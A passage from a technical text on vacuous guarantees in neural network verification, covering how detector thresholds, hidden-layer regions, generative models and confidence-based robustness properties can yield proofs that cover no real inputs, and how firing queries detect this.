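Neural networks can also be confident about inputs unlike any they were trained on. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. It classified about 4,000 of them as a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Similarly, if the input region contains all possible images, a stop-sign detector will very likely fire on at least one of them. A vacuous pass is therefore improbable, but the image that makes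 the detector fire may be meaningless.

The firing query on the full pixel range is still useful when the answer is UNSAT. The detector then cannot fire on any image, so every smaller image region also has an empty firing set. The fault must lie in the detector, the threshold or their encoding.

### Values in a hidden layer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to exclude meaningless images without describing the meaningful ones. They worked with a network from Audi that takes camera images and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow. A typical requirement was that the network should never suggest steering far left when the road bends right.

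The detector for "the road bends right" is a small classifier that takes as input the values of neurons in one of the network's last layers. The detector and the controller share all the layers up to that one, so the verifier can start from these values instead of from the image. It searches for a combination of values at which the classifier fires and the remaining layers produce a forbidden waypoint. If no such combination exists, the property holds for every image, because every image produces some combination of these values.

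The researchers still had to choose which combinations to include. They ran the training images through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values. In some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons, because separate ranges for each neuron allowed too many combinations. These limits define a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, that contains all the recorded values. The proof covers only this polyhedron, so a runtime monitor in the car checks each new image and warns if its neuron values fall outside.

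With this set-up, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in the same situation, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. The proof may instead have failed because of a combination of neuron values that no road image produces.

For some other concepts, such as vehicles in the adjacent lanes, the trained classifier did little better than a coin flip, so it was barely usable as a detector. The paper attributes this to the layer's position. Late layers keep what the network needs for its output and discard the rest, and traffic in the next lane may have little influence on the waypoint. A classifier that performs at chance still fires on many images, so its firing set is not empty, but a proof that uses it as the antecedent would cover an arbitrary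 half of the images.

The polyhedron contains all the recorded images, so it can exclude every firing value only if the classifier fires on none of them. Running the classifier over the recordings shows whether it does. The method assumes that the classifier is right on all its training images, so it would fire on at least one recording if a single image of a right-hand bend appeared in both sets. The risk arises when the two sets differ, for example if the classifier learned bends from country roads while the recordings come from a straight motorway. Cheng and colleagues took their recordings from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes, and do not give the number of bends.

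If the polyhedron did exclude all firing values, the problem would show up on the road as a monitor warning at every detected bend, because any image that made the classifier fire would lie outside the polyhedron. The proof would then never apply when a bend was detected, which is when it is needed.

The converse problem is a firing point in the polyhedron that matches no image. The running example can reproduce it with a hidden layer of three neurons:

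```
n1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)    n2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)    n3 = x2
detector:   g = n1 − n2
careless controller:   f = 0.8 − n3
```

Suppose the recordings contain three objects, all of size 0.4 or less.

| Object (x1, x2) | n1 | n2 | n3 | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The separate ranges are 0 to 0.4 for n1, 0 to 1 for n2 and 0 to 0.4 for n3. They allow n1 = 0.4 with n2 = 0, where g = 0.4 and the detector fires. The controller does not brake there, so the verifier reports a violation. But no object produces these values with n3 at 0.4 or below, because the detector never fires on an object of that size.

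Bounding the difference between neighbours as well gives a tighter polyhedron. In all three recordings n2 − n1 is at least 0, so g can never be positive in this polyhedron. The false counterexample disappears and the verifier reports "proved", but the firing set is now empty. An engineer who tightens a hidden-layer region to remove implausible counterexamples should therefore repeat the firing query afterwards.

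Looking at neurons one at a time is a problem in monitoring too. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan give the example of a point that lies within the normal range of each of two neurons but far from any normal pair of values. One remedy they describe is to record which neurons in a layer are on or off together. The monitor then gives a warning if a new image produces a pattern that was never recorded.

Mangal and colleagues also verify over internal representations, using a box derived from the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate across a set of images. Such a box can exclude many real images. If a representation had 512 independent, normally distributed coordinates, a box extending three standard deviations either side of each mean would contain only about a quarter of the images, because 0.9973 to the power of 512 is about 0.25. The detector might fire mainly on images outside the box.

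### States that a closed loop can reach

A controller's decisions affect what its camera records next. Closed-loop verification accounts for this feedback by computing which states the vehicle can reach and using those states as the input region.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a wing camera. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. To generate images from states, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes a state and two latent variables, which are extra inputs meant to capture variation such as how much of the dashed centreline is visible.

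The analysis divided the states into 16,384 cells, computed the range of possible steering commands in each, and marked every cell the aircraft could enter next. When the aircraft started within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the correct heading, the set of reachable cells shrank within 16 seconds to a small area near the centre and stayed there.

Suppose the aircraft also had a detector for "the runway edge is close", and the property required it to steer back whenever the detector fires. Over the states still reachable after 16 seconds, an accurate detector would never fire, so the property would pass vacuously. It is good that the aircraft keeps away from the edge, but the proof does not cover what the controller would do if a gust of wind pushed the aircraft there. Including the starting states, or deliberately adding displaced states, would restore inputs to the region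 that make the detector fire.

A region of this type also depends on the controller. Retraining the controller changes the reachable states, so the engineer has to repeat the firing query each time.

The cells overestimate where the aircraft can go, so if the detector fires nowhere in them, it fires on no actual trajectory, provided the generated images are faithful. But if the query finds an input that makes the detector fire, that input may belong to a state the aircraft never enters. The overestimate can be large, which *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes to latent variables in the camera model. Because these variables have no physical meaning, engineers give them wide limits to be safe, and the verifier then has to consider far more images than the system ever produces.

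*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reduces computation by verifying only a random sample of starting states, though it covers all values of the latent variables for each. If the concept is rare, the sample may contain no starting state from which the detector would fire.

### Images from a generator

A generator can also replace the detector. If one of its inputs is the distance to a stop sign, the engineer can select images with stop signs by setting that input. For a generator G that draws a scene with a sign at distance s, and latent variables z for everything else, the braking property becomes:

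> for every s between 5 and 30 metres and every z in Z: the controller brakes on G(s, z).

This property has no antecedent that could fail. G produces an image for every setting, so the region is empty only if someone enters an impossible interval.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, used this approach on a network that estimates a car's distance to a lane marker. They trained a decoder, a network that turns a distance and a yaw angle into a 16-by-16-pixel image, on 10,000 pictures from a driving simulator. Then they divided the distances and angles into 400 cells and used a solver to check whether the estimate was always within 0.25 metres of the true distance in each cell. The solver proved this for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. The run took about 208 hours, with up to five cells in progress at a time. Each counterexample is a distance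 and an angle, so the engineer can see the physical situation in which the network fails.

In a second experiment, a latent variable controlled the width of the gap in the lane marker. With a looser limit of 0.5 metres and a revised network, the solver proved the property for 89 of 242 cells and refuted it for 88.

Serrano and colleagues call the result correctness "modulo the learned decoder". The verification now depends on two assumptions about the generator. Every generated image has to show what its settings specify, or the controller may fail on a "stop sign" that nobody would recognise as one. The generated images also have to come close to all the real ones, or the proof won't cover some real signs, which is the same problem a weak detector causes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that examining a counterexample can show whether the tested network or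 the generator is at fault. A successful proof leaves no counterexample to examine, so someone has to check separately that the generator covers enough of the real images.

Katz and colleagues measured this coverage by searching for the generated image closest to each real training image. One of their simplified generators suffered from mode collapse, which means it produced only a narrow range of images. It showed the runway only between the dashes of the centreline. A proof using this generator would not have covered the controller's behaviour when a dash is in view, even though the input region was not empty. In the extreme case, a generator ignores its inputs and always produces the same image, so verifying infinitely many inputs amounts to testing one image.

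They also found that their chosen generator often produced faulty images near the limits of its latent variables, so they narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8. Removing part of a region after seeing the first results is risky because it may remove real failures too. They checked that coverage had not become significantly worse.

Simplifying images to make verification easier can stop a detector from firing. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the runway study reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16. A runway's lines may still be visible at that size, but a stop sign would shrink to a few grey pixels.

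*VeriFlow* tackles a different weakness. The latent variables of a GAN give no reliable measure of how typical an image is, so it is hard to restrict the region to likely images. Abu Zaid and colleagues use a flow, a network F that runs in both directions. It turns a random latent point z into an image x = F(z), and it can recover z from x. The probability density that the model assigns to an image is

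> p(x) = p(z) · |det J|, with z = F⁻¹(x),

where det J measures how much F⁻¹ stretches or compresses space around x. *VeriFlow* uses layers that keep this factor constant, so one image is more typical than another exactly when its latent point has a higher density. If that density falls with distance from zero, the most typical images with a total probability of q are those whose latent points lie within some radius r(q). When distance means the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, this region has flat sides, and standard solvers can handle it.

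The researchers trained one flow for each digit, so the choice of training data defines the concept. When they repeated the confidence test on the most typical 1% of images, the counterexamples looked like sevens and eights instead of noise.

Solvers still tended to pick extreme latent points, which often produced atypical images. To see why, suppose there are 100 latent coordinates that follow a Laplace distribution, a common choice, with an average absolute value of 1. The absolute values add up to about 100 for a typical point, and the region holding the densest 1% of the distribution has a radius of about 78, measured by the same sum. But that region also contains a point with 78 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others, which is unlike anything in the flow's training. Abu Zaid and colleagues got better images from a distribution whose radius does not grow with the number of coordinates.

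In the version published at AAAI 2026, Abu Zaid and colleagues add statistical tests of the flow. The distances of real digits from the latent centre matched the model almost perfectly, but their directions did not. They conclude that the regions capture typical digits very well but probably also contain some images unlike the data. A proof over such a region still covers the real digits in it, but a counterexample may be one of these other images. In their robustness experiment, they restricted the inputs to a small box holding less than 1% of the intended region because the verifier behaved erratically with several networks.

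Other methods get their images from different sources. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes its regions from the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from a three-dimensional scene made of many small coloured blobs and computes bounds on every image a camera could record from a range of positions. If a stop sign in the scene is visible from all those positions, the scene's geometry determines that the concept is present, and the main assumption is that the reconstructed scene looks like the real one.

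An engineer can also keep the detector and use a generator only to supply the input region. The firing query then tests the two networks against each other. If the generator is supposed to draw stop signs and the detector fires on none of its images, at least one of the networks represents stop signs incorrectly. A person can often tell which by looking at a few images.

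## Choosing the detector's threshold

Even on a well-chosen region, raising the threshold τ can empty the firing set. Since τ is a single number that often has no obvious value, raising it is an easy way to make a failed proof succeed. On a bounded region, a high enough τ always does this, whatever the controller does.

### Why a high enough threshold always gives a proof

The firing set at threshold τ, F(τ), is the set of all x in X with g(x) ≥ τ. If τ′ is higher than τ, every input that scores at least τ′ also scores at least τ, so F(τ) includes all of F(τ′). The property at τ requires the controller to comply on all of F(τ), and therefore on all of F(τ′). So a property that holds at one threshold holds at every higher one.

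Two numbers determine what happens as τ rises:

```
M = largest g(x) over all x in X
V = largest g(x) over those x in X where f(x) is forbidden

τ below V:           violated
τ between V and M:   proved, and the detector fires somewhere
τ above M:           proved, but the firing set is empty
```

V can never exceed M. At any threshold above M, the detector never fires, so the property passes vacuously by the replacement theorem. If V = M, this is true of every threshold above V. At τ = V, the property fails if a forbidden input reaches V and holds if such inputs only come arbitrarily close.

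On the unit square of the running example, the detector fires at a positive threshold τ exactly when x2 ≥ (1 + τ)/2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 + τ, so the smallest object that makes it fire has size (1 + τ)/2. The careless controller, f = 0.8 − x2, brakes for objects of size 0.8 or more, so it satisfies the property when (1 + τ)/2 ≥ 0.8, or τ ≥ 0.6. The detector's largest output is M = 1, at (1, 1), so at τ = 0.6 it still fires at that point, and the car brakes.

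If f = 1.2 − x2, the controller never brakes, because it would brake only for objects of size 1.2 and the square contains none. Every input is forbidden and V equals M. The property fails at every threshold up to and including 1 and holds above 1.

| Controller | Brakes from size | Property holds | Holds and detector fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 − x2 | 0.6 | from τ = 0.2 | τ from 0.2 to 1 |
| 0.8 − x2 | 0.8 | from τ = 0.6 | τ from 0.6 to 1 |
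| 1.2 − x2 | never | above τ = 1 | no τ |

Once the property holds at one threshold, it holds at every higher one, so an engineer can find the smallest safe threshold by binary search. The engineer repeatedly tests the middle of an interval, keeping the upper half after a violation and the lower half after a proof. Suppose the search starts with the interval from 0 to 1.2 and stops when the interval is narrower than 0.05. It takes five queries for each controller and returns 0.6 for the careless one and 1.0125 for the one that never brakes. Both results come with a correct proof, and the output doesn't show that the second is worthless.

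A threshold between V and M avoids the vacuous pass, but raising τ can still exclude inputs the property should cover. At τ = 0.3, the input (0.7, 0.7) is a counterexample for the careless controller, because the detector's output there is 0.4. Raising τ to 0.6 shrinks the firing set from 18% of the square to 6%, and the property no longer covers that input. If that input is a real stop sign, the car still drives past it. The higher threshold also excludes the red lorry at (0.9, 0.7), which is an improvement, but the detector's output is 0.4 there too, so no threshold can exclude the lorry and keep the sign.

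### When the antecedent is the network's own confidence

The best-documented case of this problem comes from work on robustness, where researchers use a classifier's confidence as the antecedent. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the scores z1, …, zn into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence is the largest of them:

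> conf = e^zi / (e^z1 + … + e^zn), where class i has the highest score.

Ideally, small changes to an input would never change its class. No classifier that uses more than one class can satisfy this on a whole continuous region, because some inputs lie right next to the boundary between two classes. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore require it only where the network is confident:

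> For all inputs x and x′, if x and x′ differ by at most ε and conf(x) > κ, then x and x′ get the same class.

They call this confidence-based global robustness. It is "global" because x can be any input, not just one in a ball around a chosen image. In a fairness version, x and x′ differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender and agree, up to a tolerance, on everything else. Both halves of the property use the same network. Its confidence acts as the detector, with threshold κ, and its choice of class acts as the controller.

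To verify the property, Athavale and colleagues gave the verifier Marabou a single query containing two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′. Their networks had up to 50 neurons and worked on tables of personal data. One, trained on the German Credit data, rates 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks with 71% accuracy. Marabou found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even at the larger tolerances they tried, up to ε = 1.0. A 45-second binary search gave 0.75 as the smallest safe threshold.

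The threshold was more extreme for COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants. Athavale and colleagues checked whether changing a defendant's recorded ethnicity could change which of three classes the network assigned. They report counterexamples at confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, and a proof at 0.999 that took almost three hours. The network's accuracy is 74%. If its confidence never reaches 0.999, the proof covers no defendants.

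Softmax makes a vacuous answer especially easy to reach because confidence never exceeds 1, so no input satisfies the antecedent at κ = 1. A binary search between 0.5 and 1 therefore starts with an upper bound at which every network counts as safe.

Under threats to validity, the paper notes that requiring high confidence can make low-confidence networks "vacuously safe", but replies that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. It refers to research on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. But someone who relies on the proof still needs to know whether the network has low confidence, and good calibration wouldn't help much. A perfectly calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a calibrated German Credit network with 71% accuracy would have an average confidence of 0.71, below the certified threshold of 0.75. The network's confidence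 could still exceed the threshold for some applicants, but one would have to check.

### Asking the solver whether any input is confident enough

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran that check in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, repeating the robustness and fairness tasks on networks built from logic gates, such as AND and XOR, instead of ordinary neurons. Every value in these networks is true or false, so a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false formulas, can handle them exactly. Each class has its own block of output bits. The network predicts the class with the most active bits, and its confidence is that class's share of all active bits.

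For each network, they ran a binary search for the smallest safe threshold, to within 0.05. They then ran the firing query at that threshold, having the solver look for an input that attains this confidence. Such an input existed for every threshold they found for fairness, so none of the fairness results is vacuous.

Kresse and colleagues also checked robustness on the Adult data, where the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided each numerical feature into at most 20 steps, and ε is the number of steps by which a feature may change. For ε of 4 and 5, the binary search still returned a threshold, but no input reached it, so the networks are only vacuously robust at those tolerances. On a variant with five income brackets, some inputs did reach the threshold at these tolerances, at least for some of the trained networks.

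It makes sense that the failure appeared at large tolerances, because a larger ε allows more pairs of inputs. More of the inputs that the network classifies confidently then have a neighbour in another class, so V rises. M stays the same because it depends only on the network's confidence. Once V reaches M, every safe threshold is vacuous.

Kresse and colleagues point out that the 2024 study did not verify that any input meets its minimum confidence. We therefore can't tell from the published proofs whether its results are vacuous.

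The check takes less computation than the proof. The robustness property involves two inputs, but a confident input paired with itself satisfies the antecedent because its distance from itself is zero, so the firing query needs only one copy of the network. The query must use the same comparison with the threshold as the property does. If the property requires a confidence above κ, an input with confidence exactly κ is not a witness.

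### Reporting a threshold as a share of the maximum

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence without softmax, as the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class if a given kind of disturbance, such as a rotation or a blackened square, never moves an input out of that class when the input's original gap is at least δ. Their tool, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest such δ by searching for the most confident input that the disturbance can still push into another class, which amounts to computing V.

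They also compute M, the largest gap that any image can produce for the class, and report each bound as a percentage of M to put the numbers in context. The percentage also works as a vacuity check, because at least one image exceeds any bound below 100% and no image exceeds a bound above 100%.

The percentages show large differences that raw thresholds would hide. For one network that recognises handwritten digits, blackening a small square in the corner of the image gave a bound of 2%, averaged over pairs of classes. Rotating the image by 10 degrees gave 79%, and shifting it by one to three pixels in each direction gave 99%. The network's highest confidence on any image in the data set was 42% of the maximum. The result for shifts is therefore not vacuous, but it covers only images that the network classifies with far more confidence than any digit in the data. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen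 deliberately let x be any image, including noise.

For comparison, Marabou ran on the same task in a binary search over δ, with up to three hours per run. The lower bounds came from counterexamples. The upper bounds, above which the search had established robustness, averaged between 114% and 595% of the maximum confidence across the networks and disturbances. No image has a confidence above 100%, so robustness above these bounds is vacuous. Many runs used the full three hours, which probably explains some of the excess.

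The optimiser inside VHAGaR also starts from a vacuous bound. It sets its upper bound to a huge number, at which robustness holds because no input qualifies, and then lowers it. This is a sensible way to search, and VHAGaR usually got far below 100% before time ran out. But anyone who stops such a search early gets a correct bound that may apply to no inputs, and has to compare it with M to find out.

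Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also describe an extreme case in which only a vacuous bound exists. If the disturbance can set every pixel to any value, it can turn each image into any other. Every image can then change class, however confidently it is classified, so the smallest safe threshold lies just above the maximum confidence.

The same reasoning raises a doubt about the German Credit result. If a tolerance of ε = 1.0 spans the full range of every feature, which depends on how the features are scaled, then any two applicants count as close. The counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network predicts both classes, so any applicant with confidence above 0.75 would have a "neighbour" in the other class. A proof at that tolerance would then mean that no applicant has confidence above 0.75. In general, a robustness proof is vacuous if it holds at a tolerance that covers the whole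 region and the network predicts more than one class there.

### Faster proofs at higher thresholds

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, June 2026) extended the method to networks with several hundred neurons. Its tool, TwoSafe, encloses all the values a layer can take in a zonotope, a flat-sided shape that is symmetrical around its centre. It tracks the two copies of the network together, along with the difference between them, which gives tighter limits than treating the copies separately. When the limits are too loose for a proof, it splits the zonotope, as in branch and bound.

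They also introduce a weaker, symmetric property that applies only when the network is confident on both inputs. If the network confidently classifies an image as a dog but, after a small change, classifies it as a cat with 60% confidence, the pair violates the original property at a threshold of 0.8 but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version suits systems that refer uncertain cases to a person. Its antecedent has an extra condition, but any confidently classified input paired with itself satisfies both antecedents, so the two properties are vacuous at exactly the same thresholds.

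Their results for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, show why engineers have a practical incentive to choose a high threshold. These are the times for a tolerance of 0.001, with a limit of two hours:

| Threshold | Original property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | no result in time | proved in 6,914 s |
| 0.7 | proved in 6,742 s | proved in 6,355 s |
| 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |

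The paper's explanation is that a higher threshold excludes more of the input space, until the verifier has no inputs left to check. A proof that suddenly becomes fast as τ rises is therefore a reason to check the firing set.

Athavale and colleagues now acknowledge that confidence-based robustness carries an "inherent risk of vacuous guarantees" if no input in the region attains the required confidence. TwoSafe does not search for such inputs, but the researchers checked the centres of the zonotopes it had already computed and found confident inputs for every benchmark except ACAS Xu. They kept the ACAS Xu results, noting the uncertainty, because the benchmark is widely used.

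The missing witness is a serious warning that the firing set may be empty, but it doesn't prove it. The symmetric proof needed 2,838 splits even at a threshold of 0.99, so it produced thousands of centres, but a small confident area could still lie between them. Until a firing query ends in either a witness or a proof that none exists, the ACAS Xu rows in the table could describe a robust network or one that is never confident.

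### How approximating softmax moves the threshold

Marabou works with functions made of straight pieces, and softmax contains exponentials. The 2024 study therefore replaced softmax with an approximation that can underestimate the confidence. To make sure the query still includes every input whose real confidence exceeds κ, it has to use a lower threshold. The required shift depends on the number of classes n:

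> shift = (n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ,

where δ is the error in approximating a simpler curve, the sigmoid. With two classes the first term is zero. With three it is 1/(√2 + 1)², or about 0.171, and with five it is already 0.33.

Athavale and colleagues say that they run the analysis at 0.828 to certify the three-class COMPAS network at a confidence of 0.999. This can hide a vacuous pass, because the certificate covers only inputs whose real confidence is above 0.999, and there may be none. The query may still contain many inputs, for example some with a real confidence of 0.9, and the verifier must show that all of them keep their class. A firing query at 0.828 on the approximated network would return an input, so the certificate would appear not to be vacuous even if it covered no inputs.

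The running example can show the same effect. Suppose the engineer wants a certificate for the careless controller at τ = 1.1, but an approximation forces the engineer to lower the threshold by 0.171 for the query, to 0.929. At that threshold the detector fires on some inputs, such as (1, 1), and the car brakes, so the proof succeeds on a non-empty set. But the certificate, "if g ≥ 1.1, brake", is still vacuous because g never exceeds 1.

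If a firing query on the approximated network finds no input that fires at the lowered threshold, then none fires at the certified threshold either, because the query's set contains the certificate's set. If the solver does return an input, someone has to run it through the real network and compare the resulting confidence with the certified threshold.

For COMPAS, the researchers did run the counterexample through the real network, which gave it a confidence of 0.969. They conclude that the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999. The range between is undecided, and it includes the counterexample reported at 0.99. The same input shows that the network's confidence can reach 0.969, but it does not show whether any input reaches 0.999.

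The worst-case shift of 0.171 occurs at confidences near one half. For three classes and a real confidence of 0.969, the paper's formulas give an approximated confidence of at least 0.93. A query at 0.828 should therefore have returned this counterexample instead of a proof. Because the published figures are not quite consistent, the COMPAS certificate is worth rerunning, as well as checking with a firing query.

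TwoSafe avoids most of the shift at high confidence by working with the scores directly. If the confidence exceeds τ, the highest score must lead every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and the query uses this lead as its antecedent. For τ = 0.99 the lead is about 4.6. An input can have the required lead and still have a confidence below τ, because several runners-up together can pull the confidence down. With five classes, an input with a lead of 4.6 over all four others has a confidence of about 0.96, and at τ = 0.6 the query can include inputs with a confidence as low as 0.27.

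The firing query can also be written in terms of the lead, which avoids exponentials. If no input has a lead of at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), the firing set is empty. If some input has a lead greater than ln((n − 1)τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 6.0 for five classes and τ = 0.99, its confidence must exceed τ. If an input's lead falls between these values, computing its softmax shows whether its confidence exceeds τ.

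### Setting the threshold before the proof

Some systems already have a confidence threshold that the property can reuse. If a system refers every decision with a confidence below 0.8 to a person, the property should use 0.8 too. A vacuous pass would then be hard to miss in operation, because the system would refer every decision to a person.

If a stop-sign detector exists only in the specification, its threshold τ affects how many signs the property covers but not how the car behaves. The engineer can fix τ in advance from labelled images by deciding which signs the property must cover and setting τ to the lowest detector output among them. If the proof then fails, the failure is a finding about the controller. Raising τ afterwards would remove the signs with the lowest outputs from the property, so the engineer should look at those signs first.

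If a search for the smallest safe threshold is necessary, it should have an upper limit that the detector's output is known to reach on a real sign. Suppose (0.9, 0.9) is a photograph of a genuine stop sign. The detector's output there is 0.8, so the upper limit is 0.8. It is best to test this limit first, because if the property fails at 0.8, it also fails at every lower threshold, and one query has shown that no acceptable threshold exists. The controller that never brakes fails this test. The careless controller passes it, so the search can continue and find 0.6.

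If the engineer later trims the region, the image must still lie inside it, as with any firing input. M is 1 on the full unit square but 0.4 on objects of size 0.7 or less. A threshold of 0.6 was sound on the square, but with it the detector never fires in the smaller region.

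## Finding a firing input or proving that there is none

Once an engineer has chosen the region X and the threshold τ, either some input x in X has g(x) ≥ τ or none does. A complete verifier can always answer this firing query, but it may take infeasibly long, so it makes sense to start with methods that take seconds. From fastest to slowest, the engineer can run the detector on labelled examples, sample the region at random, run gradient ascent on g, and then give a verifier the query on g alone.

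A firing input found by any of these methods proves that the detector can fire. If the search finds none, proving that the detector never fires still requires a guaranteed upper bound on g below τ.

| Method | If it finds a firing input | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| labelled examples in X | the firing set is not empty | the detector misses every real sign among them, but may fire elsewhere |
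| random samples | the firing set is not empty | the firing set is probably small, or empty |
| gradient climbing | the firing set is not empty | no conclusion |
| verifier on g | the firing set is not empty, if the deployed detector also fires | UNSAT: the firing set is empty; unknown: no conclusion |

### Labelled examples, random samples and gradients

An engineer can test a labelled example with one run of the detector, after checking that the example lies in X. A photograph of a stop sign may fall outside X if X is a small ball or a hidden-layer polyhedron. If the detector fires on the example, the firing input is also a real image. If X contains several photographs of real signs and the detector fires on none of them, it's worth finding out why before searching further.

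Random sampling works if the firing set is a reasonable share of the region. In the running example with sizes up to b = 0.7, that share is 2.7%, so the chance that 100 uniform samples all miss it is

> (1 − 0.0268)^100 ≈ 0.066, or 6.6%.

At b = 0.7, the firing set covers 2.7% of the region, and the chance that 170 samples all miss it is below 1%. At b = 0.66, it covers only 0.5%, and 100 samples all miss it 58% of the time. If none of 100 samples fires the detector, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the firing set covers less than about 3% of the region. That doesn't rule out the 2.7% firing set at b = 0.7, where the careless controller fails to brake on every firing input.

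Random images rarely contain anything like a stop sign, so how inputs are generated matters. *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (2026) measured how often randomly generated test signals satisfied a requirement's precondition. For one drone precondition, the rate was 1% among signals that moved linearly between random values and 0% among another type. For a light aircraft, the rates were 10% and 17%. When the researchers expressed the preconditions in a logic that also describes a signal's frequencies, more than 99% of the signals satisfied them. A low rate may therefore result from how the antecedent is worded.

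Gradient climbing starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which g rises fastest. If a step leaves X, the search moves back to the nearest point of X. Researchers use the same technique to find adversarial examples, small changes to an image that fool a classifier.

On the region with b = 0.7, the detector can be written as g = n1 − n2, with n1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and n2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). If a climb starts where x1 + x2 is above 1, it ends at x2 = 0.7 with g = 0.4, and the detector fires. If it starts where x1 + x2 is below 1, which is 65% of the region, n1 stays at zero. The climb can then only reduce n2, and it stops at g = 0, where the slope is zero.

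A single climb succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a single sample. Ten climbs from independent random starts all fail with probability 0.65^10, or 1.3%. Restarts are therefore more useful than long climbs, at least for detectors with large flat areas.

On the region with b = 0.4, every climb ends at g = 0 or g = −0.2. At b = 0.7, every climb can also stop short of 0.3 if all the starting points are unlucky, so the engineer can't tell the two cases apart from failed climbs alone.

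### Making the request happen first

Some antecedents describe events over time, such as a detector firing on three consecutive frames, so the search has to construct a sequence of inputs. Engineers who test cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery, have met this problem in request-and-response requirements. They use *falsification*, in which an optimiser repeatedly runs a simulation to find inputs that violate the requirement. A score guides the optimiser. It is positive if a run satisfies the requirement, negative if the run violates it, and larger in magnitude the further the run is from the boundary between the two.

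For a conditional, the score is the larger of two numbers:

> score = max(−pre, post),

where pre and post are the scores of the antecedent and the consequent. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026) works through a requirement that limits a signal to 4,650. At one moment pre is 3.69 and post is −114.86, so the requirement fails with a score of −3.69. At another, pre is 1.18 and post is 102.51, so it holds with a score of 102.51.

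The antecedent and consequent can have very different scales, which can misdirect the search. Suppose the antecedent fails by 5 and the consequent holds by 102. The score is 102 and comes entirely from the consequent, so bringing the antecedent closer to true doesn't improve it. The optimiser may use all its runs on inputs for which the request never occurs.

*Vacuity-aware falsification* searches in two stages, first for an input that makes the request occur and then for one that also breaks the response. Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, tested it on a Toyota model of an engine's air-fuel control. The requirement was that after a sudden jump in the throttle, the air-fuel ratio must settle close to its target. Their tool first searched for a throttle jump in the first half of the simulated time. They made 50 runs of up to 100 tests for each method.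 The two-stage search raised the number of runs that found a violation from 9 to 29 with simulated annealing, a randomised optimiser, but only from 7 to 9 with uniform random sampling.

The two stages may not explain the improvement. When the researchers restricted the inputs to pulses that always contain a throttle jump, simulated annealing succeeded in only 4 of 50 runs. They concluded that the main difficulty was violating the response. A year later, *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2018) added a method that tries extreme throttle values first and has no separate stage for the antecedent. The method found a violation in all 50 runs, after six tests on average.

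For a detector-guarded property, the two-stage search has another benefit, regardless of these success rates. The first stage raises g until the detector fires, and the second pushes the controller towards a forbidden output while keeping g at or above τ. If the second stage fails, the engineer still has a firing input from the first.

Another option is to check tests for vacuity after they have run. *Formal Requirement Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives an algorithm that works out the time window in which a request can affect the verdict, then flags every test with no request in that window. If it flags every test in a suite, none of them contains a firing input, although an untested run might.

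*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes MELA, a tool that checks requirements on a model. After a requirement passes, MELA uses a model checker to test whether the antecedent is false at every step of every path, and reports a vacuous pass if it is.

### Asking a verifier about the detector alone

If the searches fail, the engineer gives a verifier the query "x in X and g(x) ≥ τ". For the region with x2 in [0, 0.4] and τ = 0.3, simple interval bounds show only that g is at most 0.4, which is inconclusive because 0.4 is greater than τ. A verifier that uses branch and bound can then split on the sign of x1 − x2, which determines whether n2 is active.

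- **If x1 ≤ x2**, then n2 = 0. Both coordinates are at most 0.4, so x1 + x2 − 1 is at most −0.2 and n1 = 0 as well. Hence g = 0.
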